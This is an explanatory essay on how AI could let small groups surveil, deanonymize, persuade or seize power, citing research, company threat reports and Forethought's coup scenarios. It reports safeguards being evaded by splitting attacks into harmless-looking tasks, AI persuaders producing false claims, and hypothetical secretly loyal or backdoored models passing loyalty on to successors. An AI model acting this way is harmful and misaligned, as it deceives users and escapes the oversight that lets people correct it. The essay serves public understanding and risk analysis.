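Reading a message is less useful to an agency that doesn't know who wrote it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people who write under pseudonyms. They chose 338 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers already knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web links and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for a person who matched the summary.

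The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours. A government could investigate 10,000 anonymous critics for $10,000 to $40,000. At the same rates, it would correctly identify about 6,700 of them and name the wrong person about 740 times.

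Real critics would probably be harder to find, because people who link an account to their own name have little reason to hide. In a more realistic test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing them. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of its answers correct and two wrong, though they could not fully verify them. For the other 22 scientists, the agent refused or gave no answer.

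Lermen and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, from a known person to that person's pseudonymous account. They started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, and a search program found the 100 accounts most similar to each profile. One model picked the most likely match, and a stronger one checked it and gave a confidence score. When the required confidence was set high enough that 99% of the matches were right, the method found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

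Accounts are somewhat harder to identify among more candidates. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were right, the method found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues roughly extrapolate that it would find 27% among 100 million. People who write less are also harder to identify. In a test on film discussions, the researchers split each person's Reddit posts into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. They matched the accounts of 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both accounts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

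Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI providers can prevent this, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or rank. The GTG-1002 hackers got past Claude's safeguards in a similar way, by splitting their attack into harmless-looking tasks.

### Governments and employers

Governments have already tried to use AI for this kind of work. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had worked on a tool for monitoring social media. Sales material they wrote with ChatGPT claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in Western countries.

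Democracies are also interested in AI surveillance. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. If a person needed an hour for each account, 50,000 accounts would keep 25 people busy for a year. False alarms are likely, because it is hard to judge whether a student's post supports a terrorist group or criticises a war.

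Employers can monitor speech as well as text. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Burger King was testing headsets that used OpenAI's technology to track how friendly its drive-through workers were. No manager could have listened to every order at every restaurant. Such headsets might be illegal in the European Union, where the AI Act has since February 2025 banned systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

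### Anthropic against the Department of Defense

The most public argument about AI surveillance began as a contract dispute in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. The department already used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

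In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but argued that domestic surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of any person's life, and do so on a huge scale.

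Before Amodei published his statement, the Department had said it had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Toropin and O'Brien (2026) report in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* that the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said no company would dictate how it made operational decisions. He also argued that unrestricted use of its technology would keep Anthropic from putting critical military operations at risk.

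Anthropic and the Department both said they opposed mass surveillance, so the dispute was largely about who should define it. If the law already bans everything Anthropic feared, writing the ban into a contract would hardly have restricted the Department further. But if the government may legally buy and combine the data, a promise to stay within the law doesn't prevent it from doing so. The best argument for the Department is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and that a supplier who can veto surveillance might also veto something soldiers' lives depend on.

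OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department the day after Amodei's statement. Its head, Sam Altman, later admitted that this had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March the two sides added a ban on domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses purchased personal data, which was one of Amodei's main worries. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

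But the clause, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes in slightly different wording, bans only "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that these words could greatly weaken the ban. An agency might collect a large dataset for another purpose, find Americans in it and argue that it had not intended to monitor them.

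On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Department's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions, and in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company on one of them (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the decision unlawful retaliation.

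On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court did not require Anthropic to have acted with bad intent under this second law. The Department had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

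Anthropic has therefore won under one law and lost under the other. The California injunction stands, but defence contractors still have to treat the second ban as active, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. In MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the Department said it had stopped using the company's products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

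A supplier that refuses to help with surveillance risks losing its defence business unless the full court reverses the ruling. National Law Review warns that the government could use the same law against other American companies. The Department also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so one company's refusal could delay the Department but probably not stop it. A government that ran an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't need any supplier's consent.

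### Fewer people who could refuse or talk

Anthropic's refusal mattered partly because few others might be in a position to refuse. In a surveillance agency with thousands of readers, each knows something about the work and could object, do it badly or tell a journalist. Suppose each employee has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the programme in any year, independently of the others. An agency with 91,000 employees would expect about nine leaks a year. One with 50 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of a leak in any year, and about a 90% chance of keeping the programme secret for twenty years.

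The Stasi is evidence against relying too much on this check, since it lasted about forty years with 91,000 employees and far more informants. Fear and ideology can keep a large staff loyal, and managers can divide the work so that few employees understand the whole programme. Secrecy also wasn't the Stasi's only aim. Jedlitschka argues that its power depended on people believing it was everywhere, because uncertainty about who was listening kept most of them obedient. The loss of potential leakers therefore matters more in a democracy, where exposure can lead to a lawsuit or make a government lose an election.

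A small operation would also be easier to hide afterwards. When the East German regime collapsed in 1989, Stasi employees rushed to shred and burn their files, but the smoke alerted citizens, who occupied the buildings and stopped the destruction. They saved miles of files and more than 15,500 bags of shredded paper. Fifty people with one database could delete it in an afternoon without anyone outside noticing.

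AI models can refuse too, and one that wouldn't compile lists of dissidents could replace some of the missing human objectors. But a government that suspects its model might refuse can choose another, whereas the Stasi could not have replaced 91,000 employees at once. The appeals court in Washington also accepted a refusal by Claude as evidence that it was a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied on such refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved the problems.

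### Encryption, law and fraud

End-to-end encryption can stop a language model from reading much of the text in transit, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decode a message. If 80% of the ten million people's writing were protected this way, an agency could read about 13 billion tokens instead of 67 billion. It might still see who wrote to whom and when. It could also break into people's phones, but that usually costs more per person than copying everything from one company's server. Encryption doesn't protect public posts, which were all that Lermen and colleagues' agents needed on Hacker News.

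Laws can also restrict the data available for surveillance, if somebody enforces them. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but the government can buy records from a company instead of asking a judge for a warrant. East Germany's constitution also guaranteed civil rights, but the Stasi ignored them and nobody could take it to court.

The same methods have useful and lawful purposes. An insurer already has its customers' claims, and AI could compare all of them to find a garage that bills six customers for the same bumper. False alarms are less of a problem here because fraud is far more common than organising a banned strike. If 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag about 1,900 claims, nearly half of them fraudulent. If each check took two hours, two investigators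 could check them all in a year.

Careless checking can still ruin people. The Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to select risky claims for childcare benefit, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The parents knew something was wrong because the authority sent them letters demanding the money back, but people under secret surveillance receive no such notice.

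## Could a small team manipulate opinion on a large scale?

A small team could use the same language models that can read ten million people's messages to write to those people. Whether this would change public opinion depends on whether AI can persuade people, whether a few operators can reach a large audience with it, and whether that audience then behaves differently. There is strong experimental evidence that AI can persuade people. Investigators have caught individuals producing as much propaganda as a newsroom, but most of it had hardly any readers. There is very little evidence that AI persuasion has changed what people do outside experiments.

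### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 written conversations. In three of them, participants rated a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

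In the first two experiments, AI moved ratings by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. Debaters who had competed at world championships moved ratings 6 points less than AI did, although they had researched their issues and could win bonuses of £1,000. Some then trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have said at important moments, but they still moved ratings 4 points less than AI. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved ratings by 7 points, about half as much as AI.

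In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by 21 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

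The experiments favoured AI in some ways. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. A friend, or a candidate on the doorstep, might do better. These results are still strong evidence that AI can beat skilled people in a written argument.

### More claims, and more false ones

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the coached debaters were as persuasive as AI. The limits also cut AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

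Participants were bad at noticing when those claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, examined what makes some AI models more persuasive than others. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

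Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values moved opinions less than either.

Personal information about the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and political party. This increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. The result is evidence against the common fear that personal data makes propaganda irresistible, though a government with years of someone's private messages might do better.

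A small team would not need the newest model. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, which they had trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the most promising one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models can match "massive, proprietary AI systems".

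But the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, and the researchers had trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they measured how much people changed their minds. Few small teams have such data. Britain's AISI, which supported both studies, does not let researchers share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

The methods that made AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were false.

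Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. Unlike a dishonest campaign, an honest one would have to check its AI's claims or accept a less persuasive AI.

### Personas that imitate a crowd

Most influence campaigns publish posts instead of arguing with people individually, so a typical campaign would achieve less than these results suggest. In the 2025 study, a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A team might compensate by making its posts seem to come from many different people.

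In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in Science in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that groups of AI personas could manipulate opinion on a large scale. Each persona would have a lasting identity and remember its earlier conversations. The personas would pursue a shared aim across several platforms, varying their tone and arguments and adapting to people's replies. They would need very little human supervision, so one person could run thousands.

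Older automated accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, to make a topic look popular and get platforms to recommend it. Platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. AI personas could write in local slang, post at irregular times and spend months discussing football before they mentioned politics.

Suppose 60 residents discuss a planned road in a town's online group, and 40 of them support it. Someone who adds 50 personas opposed to the road turns a two-thirds majority in favour into a 64% majority against. Even if the personas win no arguments, residents may change their minds or stop posting because they think most of their neighbours disagree with them. The trick would work less well in a town where people also discuss the road in person.

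Schroeder and colleagues present most of this as a projection. They also describe a 2016 campaign in which Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that employed people to run fake accounts, tried to influence Americans on Twitter. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the cost and slowness of human operators. But better and cheaper posts alone wouldn't have reached the users who never saw the old ones.

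### Seventy news sites and hardly any readers

One documented network shows how much a very small operation can publish. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, posing as independent local newsrooms, to a French advertising agency that used a single Claude account. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. At two hours per article, one journalist would have needed about ten years to write them.

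Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real newspapers. It sometimes gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences, and the agency signed the articles with the names of invented journalists. Anthropic concluded that the network probably supported whichever side was paying. On 11 September 2025 its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI personas to avoid such clumsy coordination.

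Most of the articles drew little visible response from real people. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. But the agency registered the sites in mid-2025, and the report covers operations Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network probably had several months to find readers.

Other operations in the same report had similar results, unless they already had a way to reach the public.

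| Who ran it | What they made with Claude | What Anthropic found about the audience |
|---|---|---|
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines for livestreams aimed at rural voters | Matching videos on several channels, but no evidence of a wider audience |
| One person in Kenya | Political posts in batches of 50, written to look spontaneous | None outside the network |
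| A Turkish technology company | A system for about 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site aimed at Malaysia | No evidence that it reached real communities |
| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts and articles for a local radio station | Daily FM broadcasts, which local news outlets also carried |

The Turkish company's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, but its users could also set how many artificial views an account would receive. The company may therefore have been more successful at misleading its paying customers than at misleading anyone else.

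OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports much the same. It describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. Most of their posts got little or no response. OpenAI depends on data centres and so has an interest in discrediting their opponents, but it acknowledged that the campaign drew on concerns people already had.

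OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian-linked operation in which some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. A small team can use AI to write a thousand posts in minutes, but it would still need accounts with large followings, which AI can't instantly supply.

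AI may not yet have made large propaganda staffs unnecessary. The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against critics of the government. According to those reports, the campaign used AI, but it also had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

AI companies' reports may understate the danger because they leave out networks that investigators never found. As with cyberattacks, Anthropic sees little of what happens outside its own service. Companies also have a reason to emphasise that they stopped an operation early. Still, these cases and the Russian campaign of 2016 suggest that propaganda rarely failed for lack of text.

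### Who would listen for 14 minutes?

The participants in the persuasion experiments earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to take part. Most people would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss housing policy for 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that platforms may make it harder for automated accounts to contact people.

Suppose a team trying to influence a region of a million voters gets 1% of them to have a 14-minute conversation. One canvasser would need 2,333 hours for those 10,000 conversations, more than a year of full-time work. AI could hold all of them in an afternoon. If each conversation moved an opinion by 13 points, the average across the region would move by 0.13 points. If the effect faded as it did in the experiments, 0.02 points would be left after several months. To move the average by a full point even briefly, the team would need about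 77,000 people to have the conversation.

A small shift could still decide a very close vote, and a team could save its conversations for the last few days before it. But the experiments measured gifts of up to £1 and opinions about policies, not votes. Changing how someone votes may be harder, because people have often supported the same party for years.

AI's influence could also be greater than these findings suggest, because people might talk to an AI many times and nobody yet knows whether the effects would add up. Societies also cannot count on people to dismiss arguments they know a machine wrote, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

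The best reply to the argument from attention is that hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots for advice, so a developer doesn't have to persuade anyone to start a conversation. If a biased assistant moved each of 100 million users by half a point, the total shift would equal that of almost four million conversations like those in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

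This is a good reason to worry about the few people who decide how a popular assistant behaves, but weaker evidence that they could change public opinion unnoticed. The models in the experiments had instructions to persuade, whereas people mostly ask assistants for help with their own tasks. Users and journalists can also compare answers from different companies' assistants, although a small, consistent bias could be hard to spot.

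An outside group might try to influence AI assistants through their training data. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which repeats the same articles on hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so they seem to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training AI. If this worked, a small group could reach an assistant's users without any followers of its own. The sites are evidence that someone is trying this, but they don't show that it works.

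Operators can also exploit existing relationships. Anthropic found that an operation linked to an Iranian opposition group had told Claude to imitate a real activist. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts on Telegram, a messaging service, to learn his style, then held political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation sent one invented news story to more than 30 of them, a small audience, but one with a reason to read the story and believe it.

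Harassment needs to reach even fewer people. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI personas to flood journalists, politicians and dissidents with abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to their replies. A campaign that can't persuade many voters might still drive an investigative reporter out of public life, since the reporter can hardly avoid reading the messages.

### False reviews, experts and advertisements

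A business can profit from deception even when it fools too few people to swing an election. If a fraudster spends $1,000 on advertisements that 100,000 people see, and ten of them lose $500 each to the fraud, the fraudster makes $4,000. Ten votes out of 100,000 would rarely change an election result. Businesses can also buy advertising to get the attention that fake news sites lack.

In February 2026, OpenAI described a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis, run by a criminal group that probably operated from Cambodia. The group used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over, using ChatGPT to translate and to write messages that pressed the victims for larger and larger payments.

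OpenAI thinks the group probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though this estimate is based mostly on what the criminals typed into ChatGPT. The advertisements seem to have been a major reason the scheme found victims. The group had separate departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the staff, so it wasn't a tiny team.

Fake experts are just as easy to create. Another group invented at least six law firms that offered to recover money people had lost in earlier frauds. It used ChatGPT to write messages in the style of an American lawyer and to make fake membership cards for a bar association. Checking a lawyer's registration takes a few minutes, but people who have just lost their savings may be too desperate to do it.

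Ordinary marketing can use the methods of political propaganda. The person in Kenya who produced political posts in batches of 50 used the same template for shops and brands. In one case, Claude turned an advertisement into posts that looked like customers' remarks, with a link in every fifth one.

Reviews are an obvious target for small firms. If a product has 20 honest reviews that average 3.5 stars, 30 fake five-star reviews would raise its average to 4.4. At the price Anthropic charged for Claude Mythos Preview, 30 reviews of 100 words each would cost about 50 cents to write. The accounts would cost more. If the shop accepts reviews only from buyers, the seller has to place 30 orders through 30 convincing accounts, and the shop may notice if the orders all go to the same address.

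A small firm would gain most from this if few others did it. If many did, customers would stop trusting reviews and might buy only from brands they already knew. Schroeder and colleagues expect something similar on social media, where people overwhelmed by AI-written posts may pay attention only to celebrities, politicians and other accounts that were already famous. Deception by small groups could then leave large companies and well-known people with more influence.

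## Could a small group use such an organisation to seize power?

Influence over public opinion doesn't by itself give anyone command of an army or a tax office. Whoever takes over a country also needs people to guard its buildings, run its ministries and arrest those who resist. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of these human supporters. The argument that such coups could become possible runs as follows:

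1. Anyone who wants to take or keep power needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate.
2. These people can refuse, and their refusal can stop a ruler or a plot.
3. AI could become able to do their work.
4. Somebody could make this AI obey one person or a small group, even when the orders are illegal.
5. A few people could therefore take power, and hold it, with hardly any human support.

History can test the claims about cooperation and refusal. The claims about AI concern technology that mostly doesn't exist yet.

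### Why plotters need other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. Some took very few soldiers. Sixty removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

A few soldiers can seize power only if the rest of the army lets them, so their small numbers don't contradict the claim that plotters need many people. Other units may stay in their barracks because they fear bloodshed, don't understand what is happening, or think the plotters have already won.

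Suppose an army has 100 battalions. Five support a plot, ten will defend the government, and the commanders of the other 85 want to end up on the winning side. If the plotters seize the broadcaster and convince those commanders that most of the army has joined the plot, they win, even though they started with half as many battalions as the government. If the president reaches the commanders first, the plot probably fails.

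Recruiting supporters is also dangerous for a plotter. If each person approached has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody reports it is 77% after five approaches but only 8% after fifty. Someone who already commands obedient machines doesn't need to recruit anybody.

Refusal can matter even when somebody else carries out the order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and left office, and so did his deputy. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the departures caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned the following August. An AI that carried out the order without objecting would have given the public no such warning.

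*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that AI loyal to the dictator could remove this need.

But soldiers who can refuse a dictator's orders can also overthrow an elected government. As *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts, Chilean president Salvador Allende's coalition increased its vote share from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him, and he could do little to stop them. Machines that reliably followed the constitution would have continued to support his government. AI could therefore make coups either rarer or easier, depending on whom it obeys.

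### What Forethought expects AI to change

The report assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025. This AI surpasses the best human experts at planning, persuasion, public administration, weapons development and cyberattacks. It can also control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

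Forethought estimates that if AI could match people using the same amount of computing, one developer could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers by about 2030. Around 20 million people worldwide work in research and development. The low estimate is a quarter of that number and the high estimate is 2,500 times as large, so the calculation does little to settle whether a company could do more work than a government.

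Forethought names three things that would make coups easier. One is AI that openly obeys the leader of an institution. In one scenario from its report, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would obey an illegal order.

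Forethought doesn't expect this kind of obedience by default, because military systems would attract a lot of scrutiny. But a head of state usually commands the armed forces, so a demand for obedience can sound reasonable. It is also hard to specify when a machine should disobey. Any opponent could paralyse the army if machines refused every order that somebody called illegal, but machines that accepted every order the president called legal would provide no check on the president.

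Another danger is that an AI could have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the research staff with AI that follows orders, and tells this AI to make the next model secretly loyal. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them. Years later, an army buys equipment designed by one of these successors. Its inspectors find nothing wrong because the deception began well before the inspection.

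A model with a secret loyalty would work towards its owner's interests even in situations nobody had planned for, as a human spy does, whereas a backdoor makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. Researchers had trained models to deceive their users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects insertion to get easier once AI does most AI research, because fewer people would be watching. Detection should improve too, and nobody knows whether insertion or detection will improve faster.

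The report's third concern is exclusive access to the strongest AI, which would be a more extreme version of the head start developers already have. Executives or officials could cite security to keep the best model for themselves, then use it for legal strategy, propaganda or cyberattacks. They could also ask it how to bring about the other two conditions.

Forethought considers leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup. A president, who has legal authority over the army, probably couldn't alter a model without help. The head of an AI company perhaps could, but has no authority over soldiers. If they had to work together, each would have to trust at least one other person who might reveal the plan.

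### A military coup, a private army or an elected leader

A military coup with AI could follow from any of Forethought's three dangers. Autonomous weapons might obey the head of state openly, obey somebody else secretly, or fall under the control of a group with much better cyber abilities than the army's defenders. In each case, the army must already have deployed many such weapons. Full automation wouldn't be necessary, since a small force may be enough if the rest of the army doesn't intervene.

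In one of Forethought's scenarios, a group of senior officers attempts a coup without robots by taking control of the AI system that most officers use for strategic advice. They use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In the army of 100 battalions, this message would reach all 85 undecided commanders before the president could call them.

A company could also build its own armed force. Forethought imagines a company that automates its research and then its factories, until it owns a huge industrial base that runs without employees. When the government tries to break the company up, its head switches the factories to making weapons. Forethought acknowledges that today the authorities would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a state.

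An elected leader might be able to seize power without violence. Governments often have legal powers that they can't fully use because they lack staff. Suppose a tax authority can legally audit any of a million businesses but has enough inspectors for only 10,000. With AI, it could examine all of them, find some mistake in 300,000, and prosecute only the 500 owners who fund the opposition. Each prosecution might be lawful, and no inspector would have to agree to the selection. Replacing the electoral commission's staff with AI loyal to the leader would remove another group of people who could refuse to cooperate.

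This last route seems the most plausible, because the leader is already in office and the first steps are desk work, which AI already does better than physical tasks. It is also slower, so courts, voters and the leader's own party would have more chances to intervene.

### How power could concentrate without a coup

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours in 2025, argues that coups are only part of the danger. Automation could also take away most people's economic importance, and AI could damage the public's ability to understand what is happening. Each of the three makes the others worse, because wealth buys political influence, a confused public is slow to object, and whoever seizes an institution can use it to get richer and control information.

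In her main scenario, a fictional American company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but the council's models predict that this would cause economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could openly seize control of the council. They don't, because their AI already drafts most of the council's proposals and evaluates the options.

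In this scenario, power changes hands without military force. The president keeps formal authority but loses real authority to whoever controls the advice he or she receives, as Aghion and Tirole would predict.

Hadshar thinks people's economic importance matters because workers can strike. If AI did all the work, people might still vote and live comfortably on state payments, but they would have no labour to withhold from a government that ignored them. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she said Norway's success with oil is only partly reassuring. The Gulf states get roughly 70% of their revenue from oil, more than twice Norway's share, and she expects AI could eventually provide nearly all of a government's revenue.

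She also accepts that workers' leverage might rise before it falls. If AI took over office work first, plumbers and builders could become more valuable for a time, and they could use that leverage to demand stronger institutions.

Hadshar's claim about public knowledge has the weakest evidence. Her interviewer cited research that most people still get their news from established outlets and are harder to mislead than many fear. Hadshar replied that AI will increasingly choose what people read, because they won't be able to keep up otherwise. She worries especially about journalists and supreme courts, which are few but act as important checks. She agreed that AI could also make fact-checking better and cheaper, so the overall effect might be good.

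Hadshar and Davidson both consider all three dynamics important, but Hadshar thinks wealth and public knowledge deserve more of the extra attention than Davidson thinks they do.

### Soldiers, factories and electricity

One objection is that software can't physically control territory. Robots need metal, batteries and repairs, and data centres need electricity, so miners, electricians and lorry drivers could refuse to supply a coup long after AI had replaced the country's civil servants.

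Forethought replies that AI would eventually control robots able to do this work too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it says that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Until they do, the objection is strong in the case of a company that tries to build an army from nothing, but weaker for a head of state, who already has an army and needs only part of it to obey.

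Military procurement is also slow, but Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took only four or five years under wartime pressure. This slowness makes her more worried, because an army with little practice in vetting AI might suddenly have to buy a lot of it. If one supplier were far ahead, its own AI might be the only system that could check its products.

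### Rivals with similar AI

Other companies, other governments and the rest of the state would also have AI, which they could use to inspect suspicious software or warn the public. Outside powers might also intervene. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers removed President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in one of the small coups that Forethought counts as successful, but French troops returned him to office within days.

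*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if two groups follow the same growth curve and growth keeps accelerating, the leader's advantage increases. Suppose each group's AI capacity takes 12 months to double, then six, then three, then one and a half. A group that starts six months ahead has twice its rival's capacity after 18 months and almost five times as much after 22 and a half. With a constant doubling time of 12 months, it would have stayed about 1.4 times ahead.

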